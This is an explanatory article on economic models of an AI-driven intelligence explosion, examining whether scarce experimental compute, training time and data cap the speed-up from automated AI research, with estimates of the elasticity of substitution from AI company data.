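# Input bottlenecks and the pace of an AI-driven intelligence explosion

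## The feedback loop and the inputs it depends on

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical period in which AI systems do the work of improving AI, each generation builds its successor faster than the last, and advances that would otherwise take years arrive within months. The statistician I. J. Good set out the idea in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), which defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better machine, which could do the same. Good concluded that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow and leave human intelligence far behind.

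The argument moves straight from the ability to design better machines to their arrival at a growing pace. It skips the research in between, which needs more than intelligence. A design for an AI system remains a guess until somebody trains a model and measures the result. That takes computing power and time, and parts of the work may still need people. An input is a bottleneck if it grows slowly and nothing can stand in for it, because it then keeps total output low however much of the other inputs a company adds. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites Good's passage as an example of the common error of treating the full automation of AI research as enough for an explosion. In the paper's models, full automation can happen without an explosion, either because ideas become harder to find or because a bottleneck weakens the loop.

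### How an AI company makes progress

*When AI builds itself* (2026), by Claude developer Anthropic, divides the work of building a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) into two broad kinds. Engineers write the code, run the infrastructure and oversee training. Researchers choose which experiments to run, interpret the results and decide what to try next. In outline, somebody proposes a change, such as a new network architecture or a different mix of training data, and the team tests it, usually on models much smaller than the planned release. Changes that do well in these tests go into a large training run, which produces the finished model and can take three months or more. The company then sells access to the model and also uses it in the next round of research.

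AI agents, which are models that can run code and carry out long tasks by themselves, now do much of this work. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, up from the low single digits before February 2025. According to the November 2026 *Technical primer* from the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, agents also carry out experiments and propose ideas in some projects, while people still set priorities and judge which results to pursue.

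One project at Anthropic shows the stages on a small scale. The company asked a group of Claude agents to work on an open problem in AI safety, whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric. The agents proposed hypotheses, designed and ran every experiment, and shared their findings with one another. Two human researchers had closed about 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible scores in roughly a week. The agents closed 97% of it over 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of compute. The agents made the thinking inexpensive, but every test still required computing power, and success at small scale did not establish what would happen at large scale. Their result did not transfer cleanly to models of production size.

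Cognitive labour (N) is all the thinking that human researchers (L) and AI systems put into research. Economists count it in researcher-equivalents. Experimental compute (E) is the computing power used to test research ideas. Inference compute (K) runs trained models, including the agents that do research, and training compute is used for the run that produces a finished model. A company with a fixed stock of chips has to divide it among these uses, so running more agents leaves fewer chips for testing the agents' ideas.

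Besides the models themselves, this work produces gains in algorithmic efficiency (A), a measure of how little compute it takes to reach a given level of capability. Cunningham and colleagues report that better algorithms cut the training time needed to match OpenAI's 2019 language model GPT-2 by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. Efficiency therefore doubled about every nine months.

Growth in A, or software progress, closes the loop. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) distinguishes two effects of better technology on the supply of research work: each unit of compute yields more AI research, and the share of tasks that only people can do shrinks. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) estimates that once AI reaches expert level at running costs like those of current systems, a single frontier developer's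 present compute could sustain the equivalent of millions of top human researchers. Frontier companies now employ thousands. AI could also improve chips, but new hardware takes years of manufacturing and construction, whereas a company can put a better model to work on research almost at once. Much of the debate therefore concerns a software intelligence explosion, in which better algorithms alone drive the acceleration while the stock of chips stays fixed.

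The other inputs do not multiply in this way. A better model does not add chips for experiments, and a three-month training run takes three months whether a hundred researchers or a million are waiting for the result. Data is also a constraint. Chan and colleagues note that after 2028 new internet data will probably arrive too slowly to keep AI improving even at its present pace, and companies have turned to synthetic data and to tasks that a computer can check automatically, such as mathematics and coding. This approach suits AI research fairly well, since an agent can change a training program and measure the effect, but it suits biology less because experiments there are slow and noisy. Data may therefore limit the AI research loop less than it limits how broadly AI improves.

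### Elasticity, complements and substitutes

A scarce input matters less the more easily other inputs can replace it. Economists express this with elasticities, which give the percentage change in one quantity caused by a 1% change in another. If a bakery hires 10% more bakers and its bread output rises by 4%, the elasticity of bread output with respect to bakers is 0.4.

The elasticity of substitution (σ) describes how easily one input replaces another. Suppose the rent for an oven rises by 10% relative to a baker's wage. A bakery owner will sharply cut the number of ovens per baker if more bakers can easily do the same work with fewer ovens, and will otherwise keep nearly the same ratio and pay the higher rent. If the ratio falls by 5%, σ is about 0.5. Inputs are complements when σ is below 1, as it plausibly is for ovens and bakers, and substitutes when σ is above 1, as with butter and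 margarine.

The difference is greatest when one input becomes abundant. Suppose the bakery has two ovens and can hire unlimited bakers. If bakers and ovens are complements, the first few hires help a good deal, but later ones help less and less, and output approaches a ceiling set by the two ovens. If they are substitutes, output keeps rising with every hire, without a ceiling. Economists usually model these relationships with a CES function, a formula that combines inputs while holding σ constant.

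When inputs are complements, it is also true that losing much of one input can reduce output far more than adding to it would raise output. This weakens an argument by Chan and colleagues for large speed-ups. They argue that AI progress would probably slow dramatically if today's human researchers were a tenth as numerous or worked ten times slower, and they take this as a reason to think that a much larger and faster workforce could speed it up substantially. The premise is hard to dispute, but it gives only weak support to the conclusion. A bakery that lost nine in ten of its bakers would make far less bread, but with ten times its current staff it might make only a little more. The thought experiment shows that research needs labour, but whether more labour would help depends on σ between cognitive labour and experimental compute, and on how close research already is to its ceiling.

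### The law of motion

Most economic models of AI progress combine all the research inputs into a single quantity, research effort (R), and link it to progress with one equation:

dA/dt = δ · R^λ · A^(1−β)

The left-hand side is the rate at which algorithmic efficiency rises. On the right, δ is a constant that sets the overall productivity of research. The other two parameters represent diminishing returns to research.

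The exponent λ (lambda) captures the loss from duplicated work. Doubling research effort doubles the rate of progress if λ is 1, but raises it by only about 41% if λ is 0.5. The loss occurs because teams working at the same time pursue the same ideas and have trouble coordinating. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, calls this the stepping-on-toes effect.

The parameter β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, an effect called fishing out. Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate of efficiency, δ · R^λ · A^(−β). If β is above zero and research effort R stays constant, this rate falls as A rises, so steady growth takes ever more effort. The steady growth rate of A is λ/β times the growth rate of R. If λ/β is 0.5, research effort that grows by 20% a year sustains efficiency growth of about 10% a year.

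The equation comes from the study of whole economies. In one class of growth models, which includes one by the economist Paul Romer, a larger research workforce produces a permanently higher growth rate, as the equation also implies when β is zero. The history of industrialised economies did not fit this prediction, so *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth* (Jones, 1995) modified Romer's model. In the modified version, long-run growth depends on how fast the research workforce grows, and ultimately on population growth.

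Direct measurements came later, when Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) compared research effort with results across industries, products and firms in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* They found effort rising substantially and output per researcher falling sharply nearly everywhere they looked. The best-known case is Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of components on a computer chip. Sustaining that doubling now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Because these figures come from research done by people, they give good reason to expect β above zero in AI as well, but they don't determine its value there.

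In the economy Jones described, research effort R grows with the population. In an AI company, R can grow because A has grown, since more efficient algorithms let the same chips do more research. Cunningham and colleagues show that the strength of such a loop is the product of the elasticities along it. Suppose a 1% rise in A yields 1% more cognitive labour. If cognitive labour were the only input to research, R would also rise by 1%, and the rate of progress would rise by λ%. If experiments limit the work, the same additional labour might raise R by only 0.1%, and the loop would be a tenth as strong even though the AI systems were just as capable.

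### Automation, speed-up and self-sustaining acceleration

Discussions of AI research often run together three developments that can occur separately.

Full automation means that AI systems can do all the work of AI research. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, call such systems ASARA, short for AI Systems for AI R&D Automation. Cunningham and colleagues use the related term "automatability" to mean that AI can make technological improvements at least equal to those of human researchers for the same money. A company could reach that point and still employ people, because of regulation or because organisations change slowly. Neither definition covers the pace of progress. A fully automated laboratory that spent most of its time waiting for chips might advance little faster than one staffed by people. For the same reason, the share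 of code that AI writes measures automation but does not by itself show that progress has become faster.

A one-off speed-up raises the pace of progress by some multiple and then adds nothing further. If λ is 0.5 and β is 1 (illustrative values), a permanent tenfold increase in research effort immediately raises the growth rate of efficiency by a factor of about 3.2. Growth then slows as the easier ideas run out. The efficiency gains are permanent, but by the time A has risen by a factor of 3.2, growth has returned to its original rate.

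Self-sustaining acceleration also requires progress to keep getting faster with no growth in people or compute from outside the loop, so the growth rate of A must increase with A. In the law of motion, this means that the boost each advance gives to research effort has to outweigh both the duplication of work and the depletion of ideas. Eth and Davidson treat this step separately from the previous one. They first argue that automated researchers would soon outnumber the leading human ones by orders of magnitude and make progress much faster than today. They then ask whether progress would keep accelerating, and name fixed computing power and training time as the two main obstacles.

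According to Cunningham and colleagues, historical estimates for software and AI suggest that accumulated knowledge does not produce this kind of acceleration by itself. Any acceleration would have to come from AI's growing contribution to research. Earlier technologies also fed back into their own improvement. Better chips, for example, run better software for designing chips. Chan and colleagues think AI differs in the share of the work it can affect. As AI takes over more research tasks, each software advance speeds up a larger part of the process that produces the next one. An acceleration that starts this way could still stop, because the elasticities along the loop can fall as scarce inputs begin to bind.

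An intelligence explosion in Good's sense is self-sustaining acceleration, in which each advance raises the pace of the next, but usage varies. Cunningham and colleagues reserve the term for models in which capabilities reach infinity in a finite time. Ord doubts that anyone in the field literally expects this, and shows that progress can outpace every exponential curve without reaching infinity in a finite time. Chan and colleagues use the looser test of years of progress compressed into months or less, which a large one-off speed-up could meet for a while without being self-sustaining.

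If thinking becomes abundant while experiments, human work and time remain scarce, the effect on the pace of AI progress depends on three things. The first is how high a limit the scarce inputs put on the pace of research, compared with today's pace. The second is how long progress would stay near its old pace before the additional thinking made a large difference. The third is what could raise the limit, such as more computing power or research organised to need fewer or smaller experiments.

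## How scarce computing power limits research when thinking is abundant

With the CES function, economists can calculate how far abundant thinking could speed up AI research. Here it combines experimental compute (E) and cognitive labour (N) into research effort (R):

R = [a·E^ρ + (1−a)·N^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ−1)/σ

The weight a, between 0 and 1, sets how much experimental compute matters at the starting point. The parameter ρ (rho) is the elasticity of substitution, σ, rewritten to suit the formula. It is negative when the inputs are complements, zero when σ is 1, and positive when the inputs are substitutes.

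### Deriving the ceiling

If E and N are measured as multiples of today's values, both equal 1 today. R then also equals 1 today, so its later values are multiples of today's too. If E stays at 1 while N grows, the formula becomes R = [a + (1−a)·N^ρ]^(1/ρ).

When ρ is negative, N^ρ shrinks as N grows. If ρ is −0.2, N^ρ is 0.63 with ten times today's labour, 0.40 with a hundred times and 0.25 with a thousand times. As N grows without limit, N^ρ approaches zero, leaving only a inside the brackets, so R approaches a^(1/ρ). With a at 0.5 and ρ at −0.2, this limit is 0.5^(−5), or 32, so no amount of thinking can raise research effort beyond 32 times its present level.

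The table gives research effort as a multiple of today's, with a at 0.5 and experimental compute unchanged.

| σ | ρ | 10 times the labour | 100 times | 1,000 times | 1,000,000 times | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | −1 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.71 | −0.4 | 2.4 | 3.9 | 4.9 | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| 0.83 | −0.2 | 2.8 | 6.0 | 10 | 24 | 32 |
| 0.91 | −0.1 | 3.0 | 7.7 | 18 | 109 | 1,024 |
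| 1 | 0 | 3.2 | 10 | 32 | 1,000 | none |

A tenfold increase in labour gives broadly similar results in every row, so we can infer little about σ from the early effect of AI labour. The results diverge only when labour has grown by a factor of hundreds or more. Where the ceiling is high, labour must also grow enormously to get close to it. At ρ = −0.2, even a million times today's labour yields 24 times the effort.

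At σ = 1 the formula reduces to R = E^a·N^(1−a), which economists call the Cobb-Douglas case. Effort then has no ceiling, although with a = 0.5 a hundredfold increase in labour raises it only tenfold. At σ = 0, R equals the smaller of E and N, so additional labour adds nothing unless experiments grow too. Additional labour also has no effect in the model used by *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025), which treats experimental compute as the only input to algorithmic progress. The paper defends this assumption as plausible and convenient.

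The feedback loop weakens long before effort gets near the ceiling. With a at 0.5 and ρ at −0.2, a 1% increase in labour raises research effort by 0.5% at today's mix of inputs. After labour has grown a hundredfold, the same increase adds only 0.28%, or 0.01% if ρ is −1. Cunningham and colleagues want better data on σ because it governs how quickly research becomes less responsive to more capable AI. They also doubt that anyone knows the true shape of the function. It depends on how much greater intelligence contributes to research and on how AI systems differ from people, and researchers understand neither well.

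### The argument that compute stops the acceleration

*Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, an essay by Epoch AI, a group that studies AI trends, uses complementarity to argue against a software intelligence explosion. Earlier work by the group had found such an explosion about as likely as not if researcher effort were the only input. The essay argues that this assumption is most likely incorrect, because research also needs data from experiments. If thinking and experiments are complements, a software-driven acceleration can last only until compute runs short and the AI company has to get more chips. AI could also speed up chip supply, but only after it is widely deployed in the semiconductor industry and probably among that industry's suppliers.

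The evidence for complementarity between research labour and compute is indirect. Among the software fields that Epoch compared, AI has had both the fastest growth in experimental compute and the fastest software progress, each around three- to fourfold a year. This suggests that experiments matter, but Epoch concedes that it does not show how far labour could replace them. Epoch borrows an estimate from American manufacturing, where Oberfield and Raval (2014) put the elasticity of substitution (σ) between labour and capital at 0.7. Epoch considers that low enough to end a software-driven acceleration before efficiency has improved tenfold. It knows of no good estimate for AI research and cannot rule out a σ of 1 or more, but considers an explosion unlikely by default.

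Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, work out exact conditions. They suppose that AI can fully replace human researchers, hold all chips fixed, and let the number of AI researchers rise in proportion to algorithmic efficiency (A). Their conditions for explosive growth use the two exponents from the law of motion, λ for duplicated work and β for ideas getting harder to find:

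- If σ is above 1, λ must exceed β. The ratio λ/β is the returns to research (r), the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort, so r must exceed 1.
- If σ equals 1, (1−a)·λ must exceed β. With a at 0.5, r must exceed 2.
- If σ is below 1, β must be negative, so that ideas become easier to find as the field advances.

Whitfill and Wu find a negative β fairly implausible, since a constant human workforce could then set off an explosion without AI. For σ below 1, the model therefore rules out indefinite acceleration but allows temporary acceleration. If r is 3, a is 0.5 and ρ is −0.2, progress keeps accelerating until labour has grown 32-fold, by which time research effort has roughly quadrupled.

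In the Cobb-Douglas case, even moderate dependence on experiments can prevent self-sustaining acceleration, although there is no hard limit on effort. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimate r for three fields of AI, and Chan and colleagues give the central values as 1.2 to 1.9. These would be high enough if labour were the only input. But Ho and Whitfill put a at about two-thirds, which cuts the effective returns to a third of those values and takes all three below the required threshold of 1.

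### How high the ceiling could be

A ceiling matters little if it is far above the present pace. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a research note from a non-profit that studies the transition to advanced AI, calculates the ceiling for different values of ρ. The manufacturing estimate gives a ρ of about −0.4 and a ceiling about six times today's pace. Estimates from across the economy range from −1.2 to −0.15, which gives ceilings from about 2 to 100 times today's pace. At ρ = −0.2, the ceiling is 32 times today's pace, as the table shows; the note rounds this to 30.

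Forethought applies these multiples directly to the pace of software progress, which amounts to setting λ at 1 in the law of motion. If λ is 0.5 instead, a 32-fold increase in effort raises the pace only 5.7-fold.

A ceiling of 32 still allows a very large speed-up. Suppose that λ and β are both 1 and that AI labour immediately raises research effort to the ceiling. Efficiency has recently doubled about every nine months, and at that pace a 32-fold improvement takes nearly four years. With research effort at the ceiling, the first doubling takes about 12 days and the whole 32-fold improvement about a year. By then growth has fallen to its old rate. If β is 0.5, growth stays above its old rate until efficiency has risen about a thousandfold.

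The height of the ceiling also depends heavily on a. Forethought sets it at 0.5, which means that progress responds equally to more labour and more compute. Companies pay leading researchers very high salaries, and those researchers ask for more chips, so companies seem to value both inputs, which shows only that a is not close to 0 or 1. Ho and Whitfill estimate a at 0.67, with a range of 0.59 to 0.75, from the share of research spending that goes to compute. In a competitive market, that share should equal the elasticity of research effort with respect to compute. With ρ still at −0.2, their central estimate lowers the ceiling from 32 to about 7, and their range puts it between 4 and 14.

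Forethought gives several reasons to expect a higher ceiling in AI research than in manufacturing. In the economic studies, the ratio of labour to capital typically varies only about twofold, whereas an intelligence explosion would change it by factors of thousands. The studies also measure the effect of more workers, not of smarter or faster ones. In a survey that the note cites, eight AI researchers guessed how much faster AI would advance if every researcher at a company were as good as its best employee. The median answer was six times. Eight guesses are weak evidence, but if they are roughly right, raising everyone to the level of the best human staff would already produce the full speed-up that ρ = −0.4 allows.

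Forethought's preferred range for ρ in the note, between −0.2 and 0, rests mostly on a judgement about the ceiling itself. Forethought considers a ceiling below 10 implausible and one below 30 somewhat implausible, because unlimited researchers could do so much with the same chips, such as design better experiments and stop unpromising ones early. It then picks the values of ρ that fit this judgement. The resulting ceiling of 30 or more is therefore an informed opinion, and the formula adds no independent support for it.

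Forethought concludes that compute would probably not block an explosion in its early stages but could well do so later. It sees little difference between values of ρ in its preferred range until labour has grown about 100,000-fold. The table suggests that differences appear sooner, since a thousand times the labour yields 10 times today's effort at ρ = −0.2 and 32 times at ρ = 0. The note puts the chance of a software intelligence explosion at 10% to 40%. It defines one as a 100,000-fold gain in effective training compute (training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency) within a year without more hardware.

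### Testing the formula against past growth

The mix of inputs to AI research has already changed greatly, which allows a rough test. Between 2012 and 2025, computing power for AI experiments grew by roughly eight orders of magnitude and the research workforce by three or four. At the midpoint of that range, compute per researcher rose about 30,000-fold.

Suppose the two inputs are in balance today, with a = 0.5. At ρ = −0.4, the formula then implies that compute was so scarce in 2012 that 1% more researchers would have raised research effort by less than 0.02%. If the inputs were in balance in 2012 instead, labour would be the bottleneck today and more chips would add almost nothing. Neither result fits the industry's continued spending on both. At ρ = −0.2, 1% more researchers in 2012 would have added about 0.11%, which is low but more plausible. This history is therefore evidence against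 strong complementarity between labour and raw compute.

Defenders of the formula can reply that compute became cheaper by orders of magnitude while wages rose, and a company will shift toward the input that has become cheaper unless the two are perfect complements. A large change in the mix is therefore compatible with a σ below 1, and estimates of σ have to compare the change in the mix with the change in prices. But when σ is below 1, the share of spending that goes to the cheaper input should fall, and compute's share of AI companies' budgets has not fallen.

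A better defence is that research may depend on the number of near-frontier experiments rather than on raw compute. These experiments are large enough, relative to the biggest training runs, to show what works at that scale. Whitfill and Wu measure their number as x·(research compute / training compute), where x is the gain from extrapolation. If tests at a thousandth of the frontier scale predict results at full scale, x is 1,000. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used about 10% of its research and development compute in 2024 for final training runs and 90% for experiments. The experiment share would be enough for nine experiments at full scale, or 900 at 1% of that scale.

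Training runs have grown along with research compute, so the number of near-frontier experiments has changed far less than raw compute has. If that number stayed constant while labour grew tenfold, after adjusting for duplicated work and the lower average quality of later recruits, then at ρ = −0.4 the gain in research effort from 1% more labour would have fallen from 0.5% to 0.28%. Experiments would have become scarcer relative to labour without becoming a hard limit, which is a believable description of the industry. This scenario also explains companies' spending on compute, since they must buy ever more just to keep the number of near-frontier experiments from falling.

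Forethought objects that this argument wrongly predicts a slowdown in past algorithmic progress. Training runs have grown faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the number of near-frontier experiments the world can run has fallen significantly over ten years, yet algorithmic progress did not slow. But the number may not have fallen at each leading company. A developer that raises its spending per model from $1 million to $100 million can still run 500 experiments at 0.1% of the new scale for half the cost of one training run. A growing workforce could also have made up for some loss of experiments. The historical record therefore weakens the case for a bottleneck in raw compute, but near-frontier experiments could still be a bottleneck.

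### How better algorithms loosen the limit

With E no longer set to 1, the ceiling on research effort is a^(1/ρ)·E, so it is proportional to the number of experiments. A company that moves half its experimental chips to running AI researchers halves its ceiling. It doubles the ceiling if it finds a way to run twice as many experiments.

Better algorithms can make more experiments possible without new chips. Forethought points out that when algorithms become twice as efficient, a company can run twice as many experiments on models of a given capability. So the same advance that lets a company run more AI researchers also lets those researchers run more experiments. Eth and Davidson note that algorithmic improvements have made experiments and training runs more efficient in the past. If this continues, the original argument fails at its first step, which assumes that one essential input stays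 fixed.

The effect on acceleration depends on how closely experiments keep up with cognitive labour. Suppose that a 1% gain in algorithmic efficiency yields 1% more cognitive labour and u% more experiments from the same chips. If u is 1, the two inputs grow together, so research effort rises in proportion to A whatever the value of σ, and progress accelerates if r exceeds 1. If u is below 1 and the inputs are complements, research effort eventually grows only as fast as the number of experiments. Lasting acceleration then requires u·r to exceed 1, so if u is 0.5, r must exceed 2. If u is 0, the number of experiments doesn't grow, and research effort again has a fixed ceiling.

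Two considerations suggest that u is below 1. First, experiments consist largely of training, while AI researchers run on inference compute, and an advance that makes one more efficient may do less for the other. Second, efficiency gains differ by scale. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the efficiency of pretraining, the first and broadest stage of training, has improved 1.5-fold a year at small scale and 2.5-fold a year at the frontier. If experiments are small and AI labour keeps pace with efficiency at the frontier, these rates imply a u of about 0.44, and r would have to exceed 2.3. A single estimate for one stage of training cannot establish the value of u, but it shows how much a modest gap between scales would raise the threshold for r.

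If only near-frontier experiments count, u may be zero. Whitfill and Wu observe that better algorithms increase the effective compute of the final training run and of the experiments by the same proportion, so their ratio stays the same. A company that uses each gain to build a more capable model needs correspondingly more capable test models.

Some evidence suggests that small experiments are a poor substitute for large ones. The transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, brings large gains at high training compute. Research that Chan and colleagues cite found relatively small gains at low compute, so a team that tested it only on small models could have underrated it. Josephson's *How Fast Can Algorithms Advance Capabilities?* similarly reports that the algorithmic improvements that help most at scale take the most compute to find and validate.

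But researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small training runs, and Chan and colleagues think more research could plausibly improve these methods. A company could also stop enlarging its models and use each advance to train equally capable ones with less computing power. Near-frontier experiments would then need less computing power too. The company would give up some growth in capability, but it could run more AI researchers and more tests, and return to larger models later.

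Chan and colleagues regard the question as open. They think the limited data suggest that a software intelligence explosion is impossible if experiments must grow in proportion to frontier training runs, but it is unclear whether experiments must grow this way.

More capable AI can also raise the limit that compute sets on research progress. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a forecasting model of automated AI research, separates coding from research taste, which is skill at choosing directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results. Automated coding gets experiments running sooner, but further gains in coding help less as compute for experiments runs short. With better taste, researchers learn more from each experiment, which raises the limit just as running more experiments would. In the model's fastest simulations, improvements in taste are usually enough to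 keep progress accelerating. In other simulations, the acceleration fades and superintelligence is delayed until more compute is available.

### Inputs at one moment and growth over time

The CES function on its own cannot settle whether progress accelerates, because it describes how inputs combine at a single moment. A low σ means that a sudden influx of labour achieves little this month. It does not show whether this month's discoveries will make next month's chips more productive. One alternative extends Jones's growth model by placing these gains directly in the law of motion:

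dA/dt = c · A^(1−β) · (A^u·E)^κ · (A^v·K)^μ

Here c is a constant, K is inference compute, and the stock of chips is fixed. The exponents u and v give the percentage gain in experiments and in cognitive labour from a 1% gain in efficiency, while κ (kappa) and μ (mu) measure how strongly progress responds to each. The growth rate of A rises over time if u·κ + v·μ exceeds β. Fast progress in one feedback channel, experiments or cognitive labour, can offset slow progress in the other.

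That last property is also its weakness, because an equation that multiplies powers of its inputs implicitly sets σ between them to 1. This assumes away the ceiling, since enough labour can always compensate for scarce experiments. A model can avoid this by keeping the CES function for research effort inside the law of motion, as Whitfill and Wu do, while letting efficiency multiply experiments as well as labour. Then σ determines how tightly the scarcer input limits research at a given time, and u determines whether it remains scarce. With u near 1 and r above 1, progress can keep accelerating even if σ is 0.5, whereas with u at 0 and β above zero, a σ of 0.83 permits a large speed-up that eventually fades.

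## Measuring whether more thinking can replace experiments

Until 2025, the values of σ in this debate came from other parts of the economy, mainly American factories. Whitfill and Wu produced the first estimate using data from AI companies, in two conflicting versions. Thinking easily replaces raw computing power when they treat that as the input to research, but it hardly replaces near-frontier experiments at all when they use those instead.

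### Inferring substitution from prices

The method needs no measure of research output. It assumes that a company buys its research effort at the lowest possible cost, moving money between researchers and chips until the last dollar spent on each brings the same gain. With a CES function, σ then determines how far the company shifts toward chips when they get cheaper relative to wages:

ln(E/L) = σ · ln(w/p) + constant

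where E/L is experimental compute per researcher, w is the wage and p is the price of a unit of compute. If compute halves in price relative to wages, a company with a σ of 2 will use four times as much of it per researcher, and one with a σ of 0.5 only 1.4 times as much. Each company gets its own constant, so the estimate of σ rests on changes within companies over time. Whitfill and Wu count only people as cognitive labour, on the assumption that AI did no research before 2025.

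The data cover DeepMind from 2014, OpenAI from 2016, Anthropic from 2022 and the Chinese developer DeepSeek from 2023, all up to 2024. The paper counts 27 annual observations. Headcounts come from the business database PitchBook, which does not separate researchers from operations staff. Wages come from financial statements for DeepMind up to 2023 and for OpenAI from 2016 to 2018. Whitfill and Wu pieced together the remaining wages from job postings, salary websites and news reports. They calculated the price of compute by converting cloud rental rates for the chips each company was probably using into computing operations per dollar.

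Research compute is the least reliable variable because companies rarely disclose it. Whitfill and Wu estimated it as a third of the total training compute of each company's notable models in a given year. They took that fraction from one report in *The Information*, a technology news site, about OpenAI's spending in 2024, and applied it to every company in every year.

### Why the two versions disagree

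With raw compute as the input, the estimate of σ is 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, or 0.66 with an allowance for errors in the underlying data. The second version adds training compute to the regression, because a near-frontier experiment needs more compute as models grow. This gives an estimate of −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18, or 0.42 with the same allowance. A negative σ is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from 0, the value at which extra labour achieves nothing without extra experiments. Using the larger standard errors, the 95% intervals run from about 1.3 to 3.9 and from −0.9 to 0.7, so random error cannot explain the disagreement between the two estimates.

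An invented example shows how the same accounts can support both answers. Suppose compute becomes ten times cheaper relative to wages, training runs grow a hundredfold, and a company's spending on experimental compute triples relative to its wage bill. If the input is raw compute, the company uses 30 times as much per researcher, so σ is about 1.5. But a near-frontier experiment now takes a hundred times as much compute, so it costs ten times as much relative to wages. The company runs only 0.3 times as many near-frontier experiments per researcher, which makes σ about 0.5. An input's growing share of spending indicates substitutes if the input has become cheaper and complements if it has become more expensive.

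Whitfill and Wu offer one reason to doubt the baseline. If raw compute were the right measure, adding training compute to the regression should have left σ unchanged, but σ fell to about zero. This test is weaker than it looks because they set research compute at a third of training compute, which makes the added variable part of the outcome that the regression models. Controlling for part of an outcome can distort the result even if the baseline is correct.

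The same shortcut is a bigger problem for the second version. It holds the number of near-frontier experiments constant over time, and Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that the estimate could be badly wrong for this reason. Taken literally, the assumption also fits a σ between 0 and 1 better than a σ of 0. Headcounts grew, so a constant number of experiments means fewer experiments per employee, whereas companies facing perfect complements would have kept that ratio steady.

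Whitfill and Wu also re-ran both versions on different samples and with different methods. The table gives σ with its standard error in brackets, which allows for poor data in every row except the last.

| Sample or method | Raw compute | Near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All data | 2.58 (0.66) | −0.10 (0.42) |
| From 2020 only | 1.49 (0.63) | −0.77 (0.57) |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 (0.45) | −0.13 (0.42) |
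| DeepMind only | 2.30 (0.81) | −0.01 (0.42) |
| Adjusted compute prices | 0.89 (0.12) | −0.13 (0.16) |
| Local wages as an instrument | 2.77 (0.31) | 0.13 (0.38) |

They describe the results as qualitatively similar throughout. That is true for near-frontier experiments but overstates how consistent the baseline results are. From 2020 onwards, the baseline σ is no longer clearly above 1, and a different calculation of compute prices lowers it to 0.89. If the two inputs matter equally today, a σ of 0.89 implies a very distant ceiling on research effort, at around 300 times the present level.

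The method also assumes that companies respond to prices they don't influence, but leading AI companies compete for the same few researchers and help set their pay. If something makes researchers more productive with compute, it can raise wages and compute use together, and the regression will wrongly count this as substitution. To address this, the last row of the table uses only the part of the price change that local wages for skilled work can predict. For near-frontier experiments, that prediction falls just short of the strength economists usually require. Nearly everything in the data also moved in one direction for ten years, with compute getting cheaper and training runs larger, so there is little independent variation to learn from. Four companies are also too few for reliable standard errors of this type.

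Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, now call the findings inconclusive. Which of the two versions to use depends on whether research needs more experimental compute as models grow, and they regard that as unknown.

### How companies divide their compute

Other figures on the same OpenAI budget show how uncertain the one-third ratio is. According to press reports on documents that OpenAI showed investors, the company spent $3 billion on training compute in 2024, $1.8 billion on inference and $1 billion on research compute, with the research cost spread over several years for accounting purposes. The ratio compares the $1 billion for research with the $3 billion for training, but Epoch AI points out that nobody outside OpenAI knows how it separates the two. Epoch assumed that the accounts spread research compute over two years, which makes the actual outlay $2 billion, and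 added the $3 billion for training to get $5 billion of compute for research and development (R&D).

Epoch then estimated that the final training runs for the models OpenAI released or announced between spring 2024 and spring 2025 cost about $500 million, or 10% of the total R&D compute spending. The largest of these models was GPT-4.5, which Epoch estimates was trained on 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. At the top of all three ranges, the run would have cost about $1.2 billion, still less than a quarter of that spending.

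By this estimate, OpenAI spent nine times as much on other R&D compute as on final runs, whereas Whitfill and Wu assume spending on other R&D compute was a third of spending on final runs. The constant in their regression would absorb this 27-fold gap if it were the same every year. But their estimate of σ would be biased if the true ratio changed between 2014 and 2024, and there are no data to rule that out.

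Two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, disclosed their R&D compute spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) compare this spending with the estimated cost of training the models each company had released. They estimate that final runs took 22.6% of the total at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai. MiniMax's figure depends heavily on a single video model, whose training may have cost between $5 million and $51 million. Without that model family, the share falls to about 12%. Cunningham and colleagues also cite similar ratios for OLMo 3, a family of openly published models.

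OpenAI spent about 35 times as much on R&D compute as MiniMax, so the similarity between their splits suggests that the split does not change drastically with a company's size. This gives some support to a constant ratio, though not to the value of one-third. However, a comparison of companies in 2024 and 2025 is poor evidence about DeepMind in 2014.

Denain and Wu's other 80% or 90% includes synthetic data and models the companies never released, as well as experiments that test ideas. They also measure dollars rather than computation, and an hour of chip time does less computing in research than in a final run, because experiments fail, wait for one another and leave chips idle.

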